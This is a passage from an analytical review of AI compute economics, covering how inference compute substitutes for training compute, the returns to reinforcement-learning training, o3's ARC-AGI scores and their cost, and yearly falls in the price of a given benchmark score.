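attempts. Take γ to be 0.5, purely for illustration. If Δ is half of G, the weaker model needs 4 attempts. At 90% of G it needs 100, and at 99% it needs 10,000. Once Δ is as large as G, it can never catch up. On this law the price of replacing training with inference starts low and then rises without limit, and the point where it does so depends on how far apart the models are.

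However, that ceiling comes partly from adding the terms together. Roberts and colleagues also built a second version, which models how success rates vary from question to question, and in that version enough attempts will solve every question. Small, heavily trained models are the best choice in both versions, so that result doesn't settle whether a weak model hits a ceiling or keeps improving extremely slowly. The law is also based only on easy tests and models with fewer than a billion parameters, and it assumes a perfect checker. It covers separate attempts and has no term for a longer chain of thought.

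### Where more tokens stop helping

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) looks at current models, including reasoning models. Ruiloba Portilla wrote it as a fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), though his conclusions are not necessarily MIRI's. MIRI's governance team has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and Ord's warning about regulating by training compute applies to such a limit.

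He collected published results on four tests, grouped them by the number of tokens used, and averaged the ten best scores in each group. For models from every half-year he examined, scores rose with the number of tokens and then flattened. In most periods, the run that used the most tokens did not get the best score. Models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. Each curve combines results from different models, though, so part of the flattening may reflect which models happened to use many tokens. The curves also leave out repeated attempts.

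To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens for the whole test, about 14 times the 111,300 needed by models trained with ten times as many operations. Ruiloba Portilla describes this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but that would be 25-fold. The 14-fold ratio is almost exactly Jones's figure for Hex, though the match is partly a coincidence because token counts don't measure compute. If the better-trained models were also about three times larger, as the Chinchilla law would suggest, each of their tokens took about three times as much compute, so the weaker models needed only four or five times the inference compute.

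He also compared two OpenAI models released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger one had about nine times the training compute. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests agents on customer-service tasks, the smaller model gained more. He estimated each rate of gain from only two settings, but the larger model's advantage tended to be greater on harder tests. On a test like SciCode, the smaller model falls further behind as both use more tokens. This suggests that inference replaces training less effectively on harder tasks, although Ruiloba Portilla concludes the opposite at one point.

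On most of the tests, newer models plateaued at larger numbers of tokens than older ones, although the gain from each tenfold increase in tokens showed no consistent trend.

### One rate for each task and range

Putting the measurements on a common scale shows how much they differ. Some rows convert a larger or smaller trade between training and inference to its equivalent for a tenfold change in training.

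| Task | Inference that replaces 10 times the training |
|---|---|
| Hex, near-perfect play (Villalobos and Atkinson) | 5 times |
| Mathematics, easy questions (Snell and colleagues) | 11 times or less |
| GPQA Diamond at 70% (Ruiloba Portilla) | 14 times, in tokens |
| Hex, overall (Jones) | 15 times |
| Programming, ten submissions (Villalobos and Atkinson) | 28 times |
| Hex, weak play (Villalobos and Atkinson) | 40 times |
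| Programming, unlimited submissions (Villalobos and Atkinson) | 30 to 100 times |
| Mathematics, hardest fifth (Snell and colleagues) | more than anyone tried |

No single exchange rate between inference and training compute fits these results. A rate holds only for a particular task, over a limited range, when the weaker model already succeeds some of the time and there is a way to identify its successes. Ord's figure, which works out at 32 times on this scale, is a defensible and rather pessimistic guess for reasoning tasks over a hundredfold range of training, but extrapolating beyond that range is much less safe. Villalobos and Atkinson doubted that combinations of techniques like these would ever replace more than 1,000 to 10,000 times the training compute, and for most tasks they expected the substitution to stop working after a factor of 10 or 100.

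## How much of the reasoning models' gain came from longer answers?

Most of the exchange rates measured so far are between pretraining compute and inference compute. Reasoning models complicate the comparison because RL training improves answers of a given length and also makes longer answers useful. To separate these effects, a researcher needs a reasoning model, its base model (the same model before the RL training), and the number of tokens each used on the same test. AI companies have all of this but publish little of it, so outside analysts have worked with the closest pair of models they could find.

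### Two analyses of one pair of models

The two models are Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Users can turn Claude 3.7 Sonnet's "extended thinking" off, or turn it on and limit the number of tokens it uses.

Anson Ho and Arden Berg analysed the two models in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025). They plotted test scores for one developer's models against pretraining compute, fitted an S-shaped curve, and used it to calculate how much pretraining compute an ordinary model would need to match a reasoning model's score. They divided this by the compute that went into the ordinary model to get the "compute-equivalent gain". For example, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times its training compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond. For Claude, the gains ranged from 1 to 100 times,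 with a central estimate of about 10.

Ho and Berg then divided the gain into two parts. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking off to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and attributed the improvement to RL training. They attributed the further improvement with extended thinking on to longer answers. The two parts were about equal. Because the gains multiply, an equal split of a tenfold gain means a factor of about 3.2 from each.

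Claude 3.7 Sonnet still reasons in its visible answer when extended thinking is off. Ho and Berg found that it wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet in this mode, and that extended thinking multiplied the number by another 10 to 20. Some of the gain they credited to training therefore came from longer answers. They mentioned this as a source of uncertainty but didn't correct for it.

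In his October 2025 essay, Ord used the same Epoch data to make the correction. He plotted the reasoning model's score at each setting on MATH level 5, a set of high-school competition problems, against the number of output tokens on a log scale. The points fell roughly on a straight line. The base model scored 6 percentage points below this line, which is how much better the reasoning model would do with the same number of tokens. Moving along the line to the longest answers added another 28 points and took about 30 times as many tokens.

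| Test | Gain at equal tokens | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

OTIS Mock AIME is a practice version of the AIME exam.

Ord's line for MATH also explains how Ho and Berg could arrive at an even split. The line rises 28 points for 30 times the tokens, or about 19 points for each tenfold increase, so an answer two to three times as long gains about 6 to 9 points. With extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet should therefore score about 12 to 15 points above the base model. This is nearly half the total gain (roughly 35% to 45%), but only 6 of the points came without extra tokens. The comparison is approximate because Ho and Berg measured gains in pretraining compute and Ord measured them in points.

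### How far to trust the split

Both analyses assume that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the base model for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Ho and Berg considered this plausible because Anthropic had called Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking an "upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet". If Anthropic had also improved the base model in other ways, the 6, 9 and 4 points would include those improvements, and RL training would have contributed less. Ord points out that such an error would only strengthen his conclusion.

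The straight-line fits are a bigger worry, especially on OTIS Mock AIME, because the real trend has to flatten near 0% and 100%. Ord also tried S-shaped curves and reports that, with every curve he tried, the gain at equal tokens was still much smaller than the gain from longer answers.

His three tests are also all in mathematics and science, where reasoning models improved most. When Ho and Berg compared reasoning and ordinary models across Epoch's whole collection of tests, about 10% of the tests showed essentially no improvement. Reasoning helped very little with guessing where a photograph was taken, for example, or with writing fiction, so on such tests there is hardly any gain to divide between longer answers and other causes.

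Even where longer answers account for most of the gain, RL training may have saved a useful amount of compute. At 19 points per tenfold increase in tokens, the 6-point gap on MATH corresponds to about a twofold difference in tokens. If the same trend holds for shorter answers, the reasoning model could match the base model's score with half as many tokens. On GPQA Diamond, where 15 points took somewhat more than 10 times the tokens, the same calculation gives at least a fourfold saving. A developer that cut its compute per answer to a quarter without lowering the score would call that progress.

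### Longer answers need the training

Ord's percentages depend on the order of the two changes. He first adds RL training while keeping the answers short, then lengthens them. Someone could instead give the base model 30 times as many tokens first and train it afterwards. If the base model gained nothing from the extra tokens, all 34 points on MATH would count as gains from training.

OpenAI's results for o1 suggest that a model without this training gains little from extra compute. On the 2024 AIME, a majority vote among 64 attempts raised GPT-4o's score from 9.3% to 13.4%. With a single attempt, o1-preview averaged 44.6% and o1 averaged 74.4%. On GPQA Diamond, a vote among 64 attempts raised GPT-4o's score from 50.6% to 56.1%, while o1 scored 77.3% with one attempt. There are better ways to use 64 times the compute than a majority vote, and GPT-4o may not be exactly the model that OpenAI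 started from, but these improvements are still small compared with those from o1.

Most of the gain thus required both RL training and longer answers, and there's no single correct way to divide it between them. Ord's order suits a question about running costs, because it shows how much improvement customers get before they start paying for more tokens, but it is less suited to judging how much RL training mattered. A critic made a similar point to Ord, arguing that RL training raises the level at which extra inference stops helping. Ord agreed that the training makes long answers productive, but he claims that training alone doesn't provide most of the benefit.

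### Comparing the slopes on OpenAI's charts

Developers kept increasing RL training after the first reasoning models. *How well does reinforcement learning scale?* (Ord, 2025) estimates the returns to this, mainly from two charts in OpenAI's o1 post that show o1's AIME accuracy rising with RL training compute and with inference compute.

Ord reads both unnumbered horizontal axes as covering a hundredfold range. Over that range, increasing inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while increasing RL training compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. He concludes that the RL line is half as steep, which on a logarithmic compute axis means that the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases. Going from 20% to 80% through RL training would take four tenfold increases, or 10,000 times the compute, instead of 100 times.

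Ord checked this estimate against later OpenAI models. A chart from the launch of o3, the successor to o1, covered a 10,000-fold increase in RL training. The first thousandfold came from o1 and the last tenfold from o3. Accuracy on another version of the AIME rose from about 26% to 88%, close to what he expected.

Ord also compared the number of tokens that different models needed for the same score. If the slope for RL training is half the slope for inference, then 10 times as much RL training should raise scores as much as using about 3 times (the square root of 10) as many tokens. OpenAI trained o3 with about 10 times as much RL compute as o1, and o1 needed about 3 times as many tokens to match o3's performance. o3 needed about 3 times as many tokens to match GPT-5 on SWE-bench and GPQA Diamond. This would fit the pattern if GPT-5 had 10 times as much RL training as o3, but he inferred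 that increase from the pattern itself, so the GPT-5 comparison adds little independent support.

In reply to a reader, Ord offered a partial explanation for the shallow slope. A model's attempts tend to get longer during RL training. DeepSeek-R1's grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 training steps. If length grows in proportion to the number of steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times as many steps. A score that gains a fixed amount from each tenfold increase in steps would then gain half as much from each tenfold increase in compute. If this explanation is right, a developer could make the slope steeper by keeping attempts shorter.

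### Why RL training was cheap at first

Scaling up RL training was worthwhile for developers, even though performance rises slowly with RL compute, because they started with so little of it. If RL training initially adds 1% to the compute used in pretraining, a tenfold increase brings this to 10%, which raises total training compute by only about 9% (from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining amount). Ord estimates that this tenfold increase improves the model as much as using 3 times as many tokens on every answer.

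Once RL training uses as much compute as pretraining, a further tenfold increase in RL raises total training compute from 2 units to 11, a factor of 5.5. Any increase after that raises the total almost in proportion. Ord thought a July 2025 chart from xAI showed that Grok 4's RL training had already matched its pretraining compute, and that other leading companies were probably not far behind.

A few months later, Ord saw slightly more room for RL training to grow. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, an online exchange with readers (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), he said that RL compute could increase about tenfold before it matched pretraining compute, and tenfold again after that. He thought the second increase was feasible because OpenAI had already used about 10 times the usual pretraining compute on GPT-4.5. He expected AI progress to slow appreciably from 2027 onwards rather than in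 2026.

He did not expect companies to stop increasing RL training altogether. In another reply, he calculated that a company dividing its effort efficiently might increase RL training 100-fold and inference 10,000-fold. That is two tenfold increases for RL and four for inference. Each RL increase would add half as much as each inference increase, so RL would supply a fifth of the combined gain.

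### Is the 10,000-fold estimate reliable?

Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI replied to Ord in February 2026. He agreed that using more inference often seems more efficient than more RL training for tasks a model can already solve with enough inference, and that RL makes new tasks possible largely by enabling models to use longer outputs. But he thought the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure was weak, because Ord had read the slopes from a few points on charts without numbered axes.

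The calculation is very sensitive to those readings. If the RL line is *r* times as steep as the inference line, increasing RL training by a factor of 100^(1/*r*) matches a hundredfold increase in inference.

| Slope of RL line relative to inference line | RL training needed to match 100 times the inference |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10,000 times |
| 0.55 | about 4,300 times |
| 0.67 | about 1,000 times |
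| 1 | 100 times |

Ord's rounded readings of the chart, a gain of 33 points from RL and 60 from inference, give a ratio of 0.55 and a figure of 4,300 times. Slightly different readings could change that figure by several thousand. The o3 chart makes a slope near 0.5 more believable because it covers a much wider range, but it is also limited to one company's models on one kind of exam.

OpenAI did not specify what kind of training compute it was plotting. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* gives a good reason to think it was RL compute, as Ord assumes. If the axis showed total training compute, the lower points would have to come from versions of o1 that had received only a small part of their pretraining.

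Denain's stronger objection is that better RL methods can change the slope. He cites a study in which a newer method had more than twice the slope of GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm, on comparable tests. If OpenAI could double its own slope, the 10,000-fold requirement would fall to about 100-fold. The study used far less compute than o1 or o3, so it doesn't show that OpenAI could do this.

There are reasons to expect some improvement, though. Denain points out that OpenAI had little incentive to make RL efficient while it was a small part of training costs. Since then, developers have probably found better methods and built better and more varied training tasks. They have also extended RL training to many areas beyond mathematics and programming, so one mathematics exam may not capture all the gains. The 10,000-fold figure therefore describes OpenAI's early reasoning models on competition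 mathematics better than it describes RL training in general.

### Do later models need fewer tokens?

Ord uses these comparisons to show weak returns to RL training, but they also show substantial improvement at equal compute. If o3 needed a third as many tokens as o1 for the same score, and GPT-5 a third as many as o3, then the tokens needed for a given score fell by a factor of about nine over two generations, in less than a year. This is a rough estimate because the two ratios come partly from different tests.

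On the o1 chart, each tenfold increase in inference added about 30 points. At that rate, a model that needs a third as many tokens would score about 14 points higher with the same number of tokens. This is more than the 4 to 9 points Ord found for the change from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models and tests are different, but his percentages for the first reasoning models may well understate how much later ones gained with the same amount of inference.

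Customers benefit from the threefold saving in tokens whatever its cause, but it is unclear how much of it came from RL training. Companies change many things between releases, including the base model. Ho and Berg thought it very possible that OpenAI built o3 from GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o. Ord warns in his first essay that comparing public models therefore credits RL with improvements that came from elsewhere. If some of the saving had other causes, 10 times the RL training was worth less than 3 times the tokens, and the returns to RL were even worse than he estimated. But newer RL methods could make his estimate too pessimistic. To settle this, a company would have to train the same base model with different amounts of RL and publish the number of tokens as well as the scores.

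Denain gives a more recent example from FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini answered about 27% of them correctly at high reasoning effort, using about 43 million output tokens. In December, GPT-5.2 reached about the same score at low effort with 5 million tokens, nearly nine times fewer. The cost fell only about threefold because each GPT-5.2 token was more expensive.

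Developers can reduce the number of tokens by training models to reason more concisely, as Anthropic did between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4. A model can also get better at reasoning within a single pass through its network, so that it has less to write down. Denain notes that this ability has been improving quickly but that RL does not seem to be the cause. The ability may also require larger models, which would make each token more expensive.

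A model that needs fewer tokens to reach a given score won't necessarily give shorter answers in practice. In Ruiloba Portilla's comparison, newer models usually kept improving up to higher token counts than older ones did. A company can therefore use a more efficient model to answer the same questions with fewer tokens, or let it think for longer and attempt harder ones.

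## What did o3's ARC-AGI score show once its cost was counted?

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI presented a preview of o3 that had scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1, a puzzle test on which o1 had scored 32% at best. The run cost thousands of dollars per puzzle, while people would solve them for about $5 per puzzle. Ord considered the result a prime example of progress that looks smaller when its cost is counted.

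François Chollet published ARC-AGI in 2019 to measure how well a system copes with problems it could not prepare for. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has two tries at applying the rule to a new grid. Every task has a different rule, but all of them require only ideas that small children have, such as counting and recognising objects. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people who tried the private tasks scored 97% and 98%.

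### Six attempts and 1,024 attempts

*OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), by ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, reports o3's results on 100 unpublished tasks at two compute levels that OpenAI chose. With 6 attempts per task, o3 scored 75.7% and generated about 335,000 tokens per task. With 1,024 attempts, it scored 87.5% and generated 57 million tokens per task.

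An average attempt was about 56,000 tokens long in both runs, so the expensive run scaled in parallel, making about 170 times as many attempts of the same average length. It scored 11.8 percentage points higher, a gain of about 5 points for each tenfold increase in compute. At ARC Prize's current price estimate, the extra attempts cost about $453,000, or $38,000 for each additional task solved. Ord (2025) calculated in an April thread on X that o3 had written about 43 million words per puzzle, nearly as many as in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. For comparison, his ten-year-old could solve such puzzles in about four minutes.

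ARC Prize argued that brute force alone could not explain the score, because GPT-4 could not have reached it with any amount of extra compute. GPT-4o had scored 5%. But ARC Prize also reported that simple program search had reached up to 50% years earlier, and that a large ensemble of low-compute entries to its own competition had scored 81% on the private tasks. Those programs were built for this one test. o3's result was new because a general-purpose model had done so well, even with only six attempts.

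### Ord's objection

In a January 2025 essay for Forethought, Ord pointed out that nobody had tested o1 and o3 at the same cost. The cheaper o3 run used more than 10 times as much inference compute as o1 on its low setting, and the top run used more than 1,000 times as much. Readers of the published chart, which had a logarithmic x-axis, therefore couldn't tell how much of o3's higher score came from a better model. When Ord connected each model's points, o3 seemed to lie on a better line than o1, but he thought the evidence was weak. He noted that OpenAI presumably had results over the same range of spending but had not shown them.

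He then estimated how long it would take for the top score to become affordable. The early cost estimate was about $3,000 per task, and an untrained person would do the task for about $3, a gap of 1,000 times. Epoch AI had estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 3 each year, and that compute became 1.4 times cheaper each year. Together these make costs fall about fourfold a year, and

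log 1,000 / log 4 ≈ 5 years

On this calculation, OpenAI had shown what the same money would buy in 2030. Ord thought that anyone who read the jump from 32% to 88% as three months of progress would overestimate future progress. He treated the rate as uncertain because it came from training and might not apply to inference. His best guess was that AI would exceed 88% at human-level cost in less than six years. ARC Prize was more optimistic and advised readers to plan for o3's abilities to become competitive with human work "within a fairly short timeline".

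### Three prices for one run

OpenAI never sold the model that ARC Prize tested, and the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different version. Every published cost is therefore a token count multiplied by another model's price, and ARC Prize has twice changed which model's price it uses. Of the rates below, the first two reproduce the published estimates of $20 and $200 for the cheaper run.

| When | Price per million tokens | 6 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
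|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $60, the price of o1 | $20 | about $3,400 |
| March 2025 | $600, the price of o1-pro | $200 | about $34,000 |
| December 2025 | $80, the price of o3-pro | $27 | $4,560 |

Ord inferred the $30,000 estimate for the top run. He saw in April that ARC Prize had raised the price of the cheaper run from $20 to $200, and he assumed that the top run's price had risen by the same factor. He also thought this assumed increase explained why the top run had disappeared from the chart, which he took to have a limit of $10,000 per task. But the limit applies to a whole test run, as the notes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* show, and the top run exceeded it at all three prices.

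The revision changed Ord's view of o3. At $200 per task, the cheaper run lay barely above the trend for o1, and he thought o3's training on the benchmark could easily explain the difference. He was more impressed by o3-mini, which used about a thousandth of the compute and clearly broke the trend. ARC Prize has since switched to the $80 rate, which puts the cheaper run back near its original position. Ord's cautious January view, that o3 was probably better than o1 at equal cost, therefore fits the current figures better than his harsher April view.

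Later claims about falling costs depend on the starting estimate. *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*, a news article on the launch of GPT-5.2, reports a 390-fold fall in one year, from about $4,500 to about $12 per task. Starting from $3,000, the fall would be about 260-fold, and from $30,000 about 2,600-fold. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), a forum post, compares Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 75% for 49 cents, with the o3 preview, which scored 75% for $200. That is a 400-fold fall, or about 55-fold at the $80 rate.

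ARC Prize's table still mixes two token prices. It lists the six-attempt run on 400 public tasks at $167 per task, which corresponds to the o1-pro price. At $80 per million tokens, the run would cost $22 per task.

### How fast the cost fell

ARC Prize tested later models on the same benchmark:

| Date | Model | Score on ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 6 attempts | 75.7% | $27 |
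| December 2024 | o3 preview, 1,024 attempts | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 65.7% | $0.51 |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 70.2% | $4.78 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | $0.49 |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80% | $1.47 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.65 |
| Early 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | $0.52 |

The GPT-5 figures come from The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*, and the last row comes from Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. The cost in that row is plausible because *Gemini Takes the Lead* reports that the same model cost 96 cents per task on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

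GPT-5.2 Pro scored above 88% within a year of Ord's forecast, but cost two to four times what a person would charge. Just over a year after the forecast, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% for a tenth to a sixth of the human price. Ord's forecast of "less than six years" was correct, but his calculation was badly wrong. If the cost fell fourfold each year, getting from $4,560 to 52 cents would take about six and a half years.

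The fall in cost from o3 to GPT-5.2 Pro didn't come from cheaper tokens. OpenAI charged $168 per million output tokens for GPT-5.2 Pro, more than twice the rate ARC Prize applied to the o3 preview. At that price, $11.65 buys at most 69,000 tokens, about 800 times fewer than the 57 million in the top o3 run and only slightly more than o3 wrote in a single attempt. Each token may take more computation, since OpenAI charged 12 times as much for GPT-5.2 Pro's output as for ordinary GPT-5.2's. Even if that whole price difference reflects computation, the saving in computation was nearly 70-fold.

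Much of the fall also comes from the choice of starting point. The top o3 run was on a nearly flat part of its curve, where each additional point was extremely expensive. A model that scored 12 points higher than o3 with the same six attempts would have matched the top run at about 1/170 of the cost. Near a model's ceiling, a modest improvement can therefore greatly reduce the cost of a fixed score. The cheaper run is a more ordinary starting point. Measured from that run, the cost of scoring about 75% fell about 55-fold in eleven months, which was still nearly three years' worth of progress at the rate Ord assumed.

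### Training for the test

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public training tasks. The private tasks have different rules from the public ones but the same format, so some of o3's lead over o1 came from this training. How much is unknown, because ARC Prize had no version of o3 without the training to compare.

Later models may have had more exposure to ARC data than o3. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, its prompt represented the grids as numbers and mentioned neither the benchmark nor any colours. The model's reasoning still referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours that the public version assigns to those numbers. Chollet and colleagues conclude that ARC data is well represented in what the model learned. They believe that models are now overfitting to both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, so that familiarity with this kind of puzzle makes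 their scores higher than they would be on unfamiliar problems. They could not tell whether developers had done this deliberately, or how large the effect was.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did solve these puzzles for 52 cents each, but a model that has practised on a format may need much less searching than one that is new to it. Part of the fall in cost may therefore be specific to ARC puzzles and not carry over to other reasoning. o3 had also trained on the public tasks, so the later models' advantage from practice is limited to any extra practice they had.

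### Costs on ARC-AGI-2

In March 2025, ARC Prize released a harder set of puzzles that ordinary people could still solve. At least two testers solved each task that ARC Prize kept. Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models* reports estimated scores of 4% for OpenAI's o3 at its lower compute setting and 1% for its o1-pro. The 75.7% on the older puzzles had therefore shown a much narrower ability than it suggested.

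Scores then rose quickly, and costs fell:

| Date | System | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Grok 4 | about 16% | $2 to $4 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | 54% | $31 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2, highest reasoning setting | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | $15.72 |
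| Early 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | $0.96 |

On ARC-AGI-2, too, better models soon achieved at low cost what had first required an expensive use of inference compute. Poetiq, a company that builds harnesses (software that runs a model in a loop), had Gemini 3 Pro propose a solution, check it against the examples and improve it. This raised the model's score by 23 points, at 38 times the cost. Weeks later, GPT-5.2 came within about a point of Poetiq's score for a sixteenth of the price. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Poetiq's score by 23 points for about a thirtieth of the price.

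The speed is similar to that on ARC-AGI-1, but the comparison again starts from an expensive run. Between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the cost per task rose slightly while the score more than doubled. The two scores are too far apart to show how much cheaper any given score became.

The progress surprised even the people who ran the test. In its review of the year's competition, ARC Prize (2025) judged that further gains in accuracy depended mainly on engineering, while greater efficiency still needed new scientific ideas. The winning entry had scored 24% at 20 cents per task. Within a few months, Gemini 3.1 Pro tripled that score at about five times the cost, although it would not have met the competition's requirement that entries be open source.

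ARC-AGI-2 is only a partial check on overfitting, because it uses the same format as the older test and takes its public training tasks from it. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports an observer's objection that Poetiq's method is specific to these puzzles and may not transfer to real work.

### What ARC Prize publishes about ARC-AGI-3

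ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with interactive games whose rules and goals a player has to discover. It measures efficiency in moves. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the score for each level as

(human moves / AI moves)², up to a maximum of 1

An AI that takes ten times as many moves as a person on a level therefore scores 1% for that level, however little it costs to run. Every frontier model scored below 1% when the test launched, and Claude Opus 4.8 later reached 1.5% for about $10,000, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. That cost is for a whole run, so it is not comparable with the costs per task on the older tests.

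The most detailed cost data, from September 2026, is in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize used two harnesses. The Standard harness, which is the same for all companies, carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
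|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

With both harnesses, the highest effort setting was the cheapest. With the Standard harness, it also scored nearly twice as high as the model with no reasoning, at about half the cost. This is probably because a model that thinks before moving needs fewer moves, and each move adds tokens. In a long interactive task, more inference at each step can therefore reduce total inference. This did not happen when o3 made a thousand separate attempts at a puzzle.

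Better memory also saved money, since the best result with the Provider Adapter harness was 37 points higher than with the Standard one and cost about $7,000 less. Comparing costs between companies therefore requires knowing which harness each one used. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts that companies may use different general-purpose settings "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

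People probably remain cheaper at these games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game completed. It does not state how many games Astra's run included, but the run cost about $18,800, so it would have needed more than 1,000 games to match the $17.78 paid per completed game. Chollet and colleagues had planned hundreds of games for the whole benchmark. ARC Prize also offers a comparison much less favourable to AI, which counts only the energy a tester's brain uses, priced as electricity at 0.067 cents per game.

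Less cost information has been published for other recent models. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) describes the model's results on the two older tests as competitive with earlier leaders at "slightly higher cost", but gives no dollar figure. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 98.5%, 95.8% and 100% on the three versions of the test, also without costs. Ten models in that list share the top score of 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, so only cost could still separate them on that test.

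## How much progress remains when cost is held fixed, and how fast do prices fall?

On ARC-AGI-1, the cost of scoring about 75% fell roughly 55-fold in eleven months. One family of puzzles is weak evidence about AI prices in general. Several research groups have estimated the trend from many models and tests, and their estimates range from a fall of about 40% a year to one of 900-fold a year. Much of the gap arises because the groups held different things fixed.

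### Three measures that can move at once

The fixed-capability price is the lowest price, at a given date, of reaching a given score. The fixed-budget score is the best score that a given amount of money will buy at that date. Frontier cost is the cost of running whichever model holds the top score. Suppose an invented market offers the following:

| Spent per question | Best score, first year | Best score, second year |
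|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 50% | 62% |
| 20 cents | 55% | 70% |
| $1 | 70% | 78% |
| $5 | 70% | 90% |

In the first year, the highest score at any price is 70%, which costs a dollar. A year later, the same score costs 20 cents, so the fixed-capability price has fallen fivefold. A customer who still spends a dollar now gets 78%. But the top score now costs $5, so frontier cost has risen fivefold.

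The record score rose by 20 points, but the best score a customer could get for a dollar rose by 8. The best score for 20 cents rose by 15, so how much progress remains at fixed cost also depends on the budget.

### The price of a given score

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated all three measures from the same data. They used Epoch AI's data on how many tokens each model used on a test, and token prices from Artificial Analysis, which tracks models and their prices. Artificial Analysis shows current prices, so the researchers recovered older ones from archived copies of its pages from April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied each model's token count by its cheapest provider's price, and counted each later price change as a new observation. This gave 138 observations of 93 models on GPQA Diamond, but only 21 observations of 19 models on SWE-bench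 Verified.

They then fitted this equation to each test:

log(price) = a + b × logit(score) + c × year

The logit of a score is ln(score / (1 − score)). It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where each extra point is harder to gain. The number c is the yearly change in price for a given score. In their main analysis, the researchers left out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price, since a customer who cared only about those two things would not buy it. The remaining models make up the price-performance frontier.

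| Test | Yearly fall in price, all frontier models | 90% interval | Yearly fall, open-weight models only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 | 4.6 times |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 | 4.7 times |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32.2 | too few models |

The overall estimate is that prices fall by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. The evidence is fairly good for science questions and mathematics, but weak for programming, because that estimate uses 13 observations and its interval includes the possibility that prices rose.

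Prices also fell at very different rates for different scores. When Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by GPQA score, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest group and 1.7-fold for the lowest. When they included models off the frontier, the overall rates dropped to 3.8-fold a year on GPQA and 7.0-fold on AIME.

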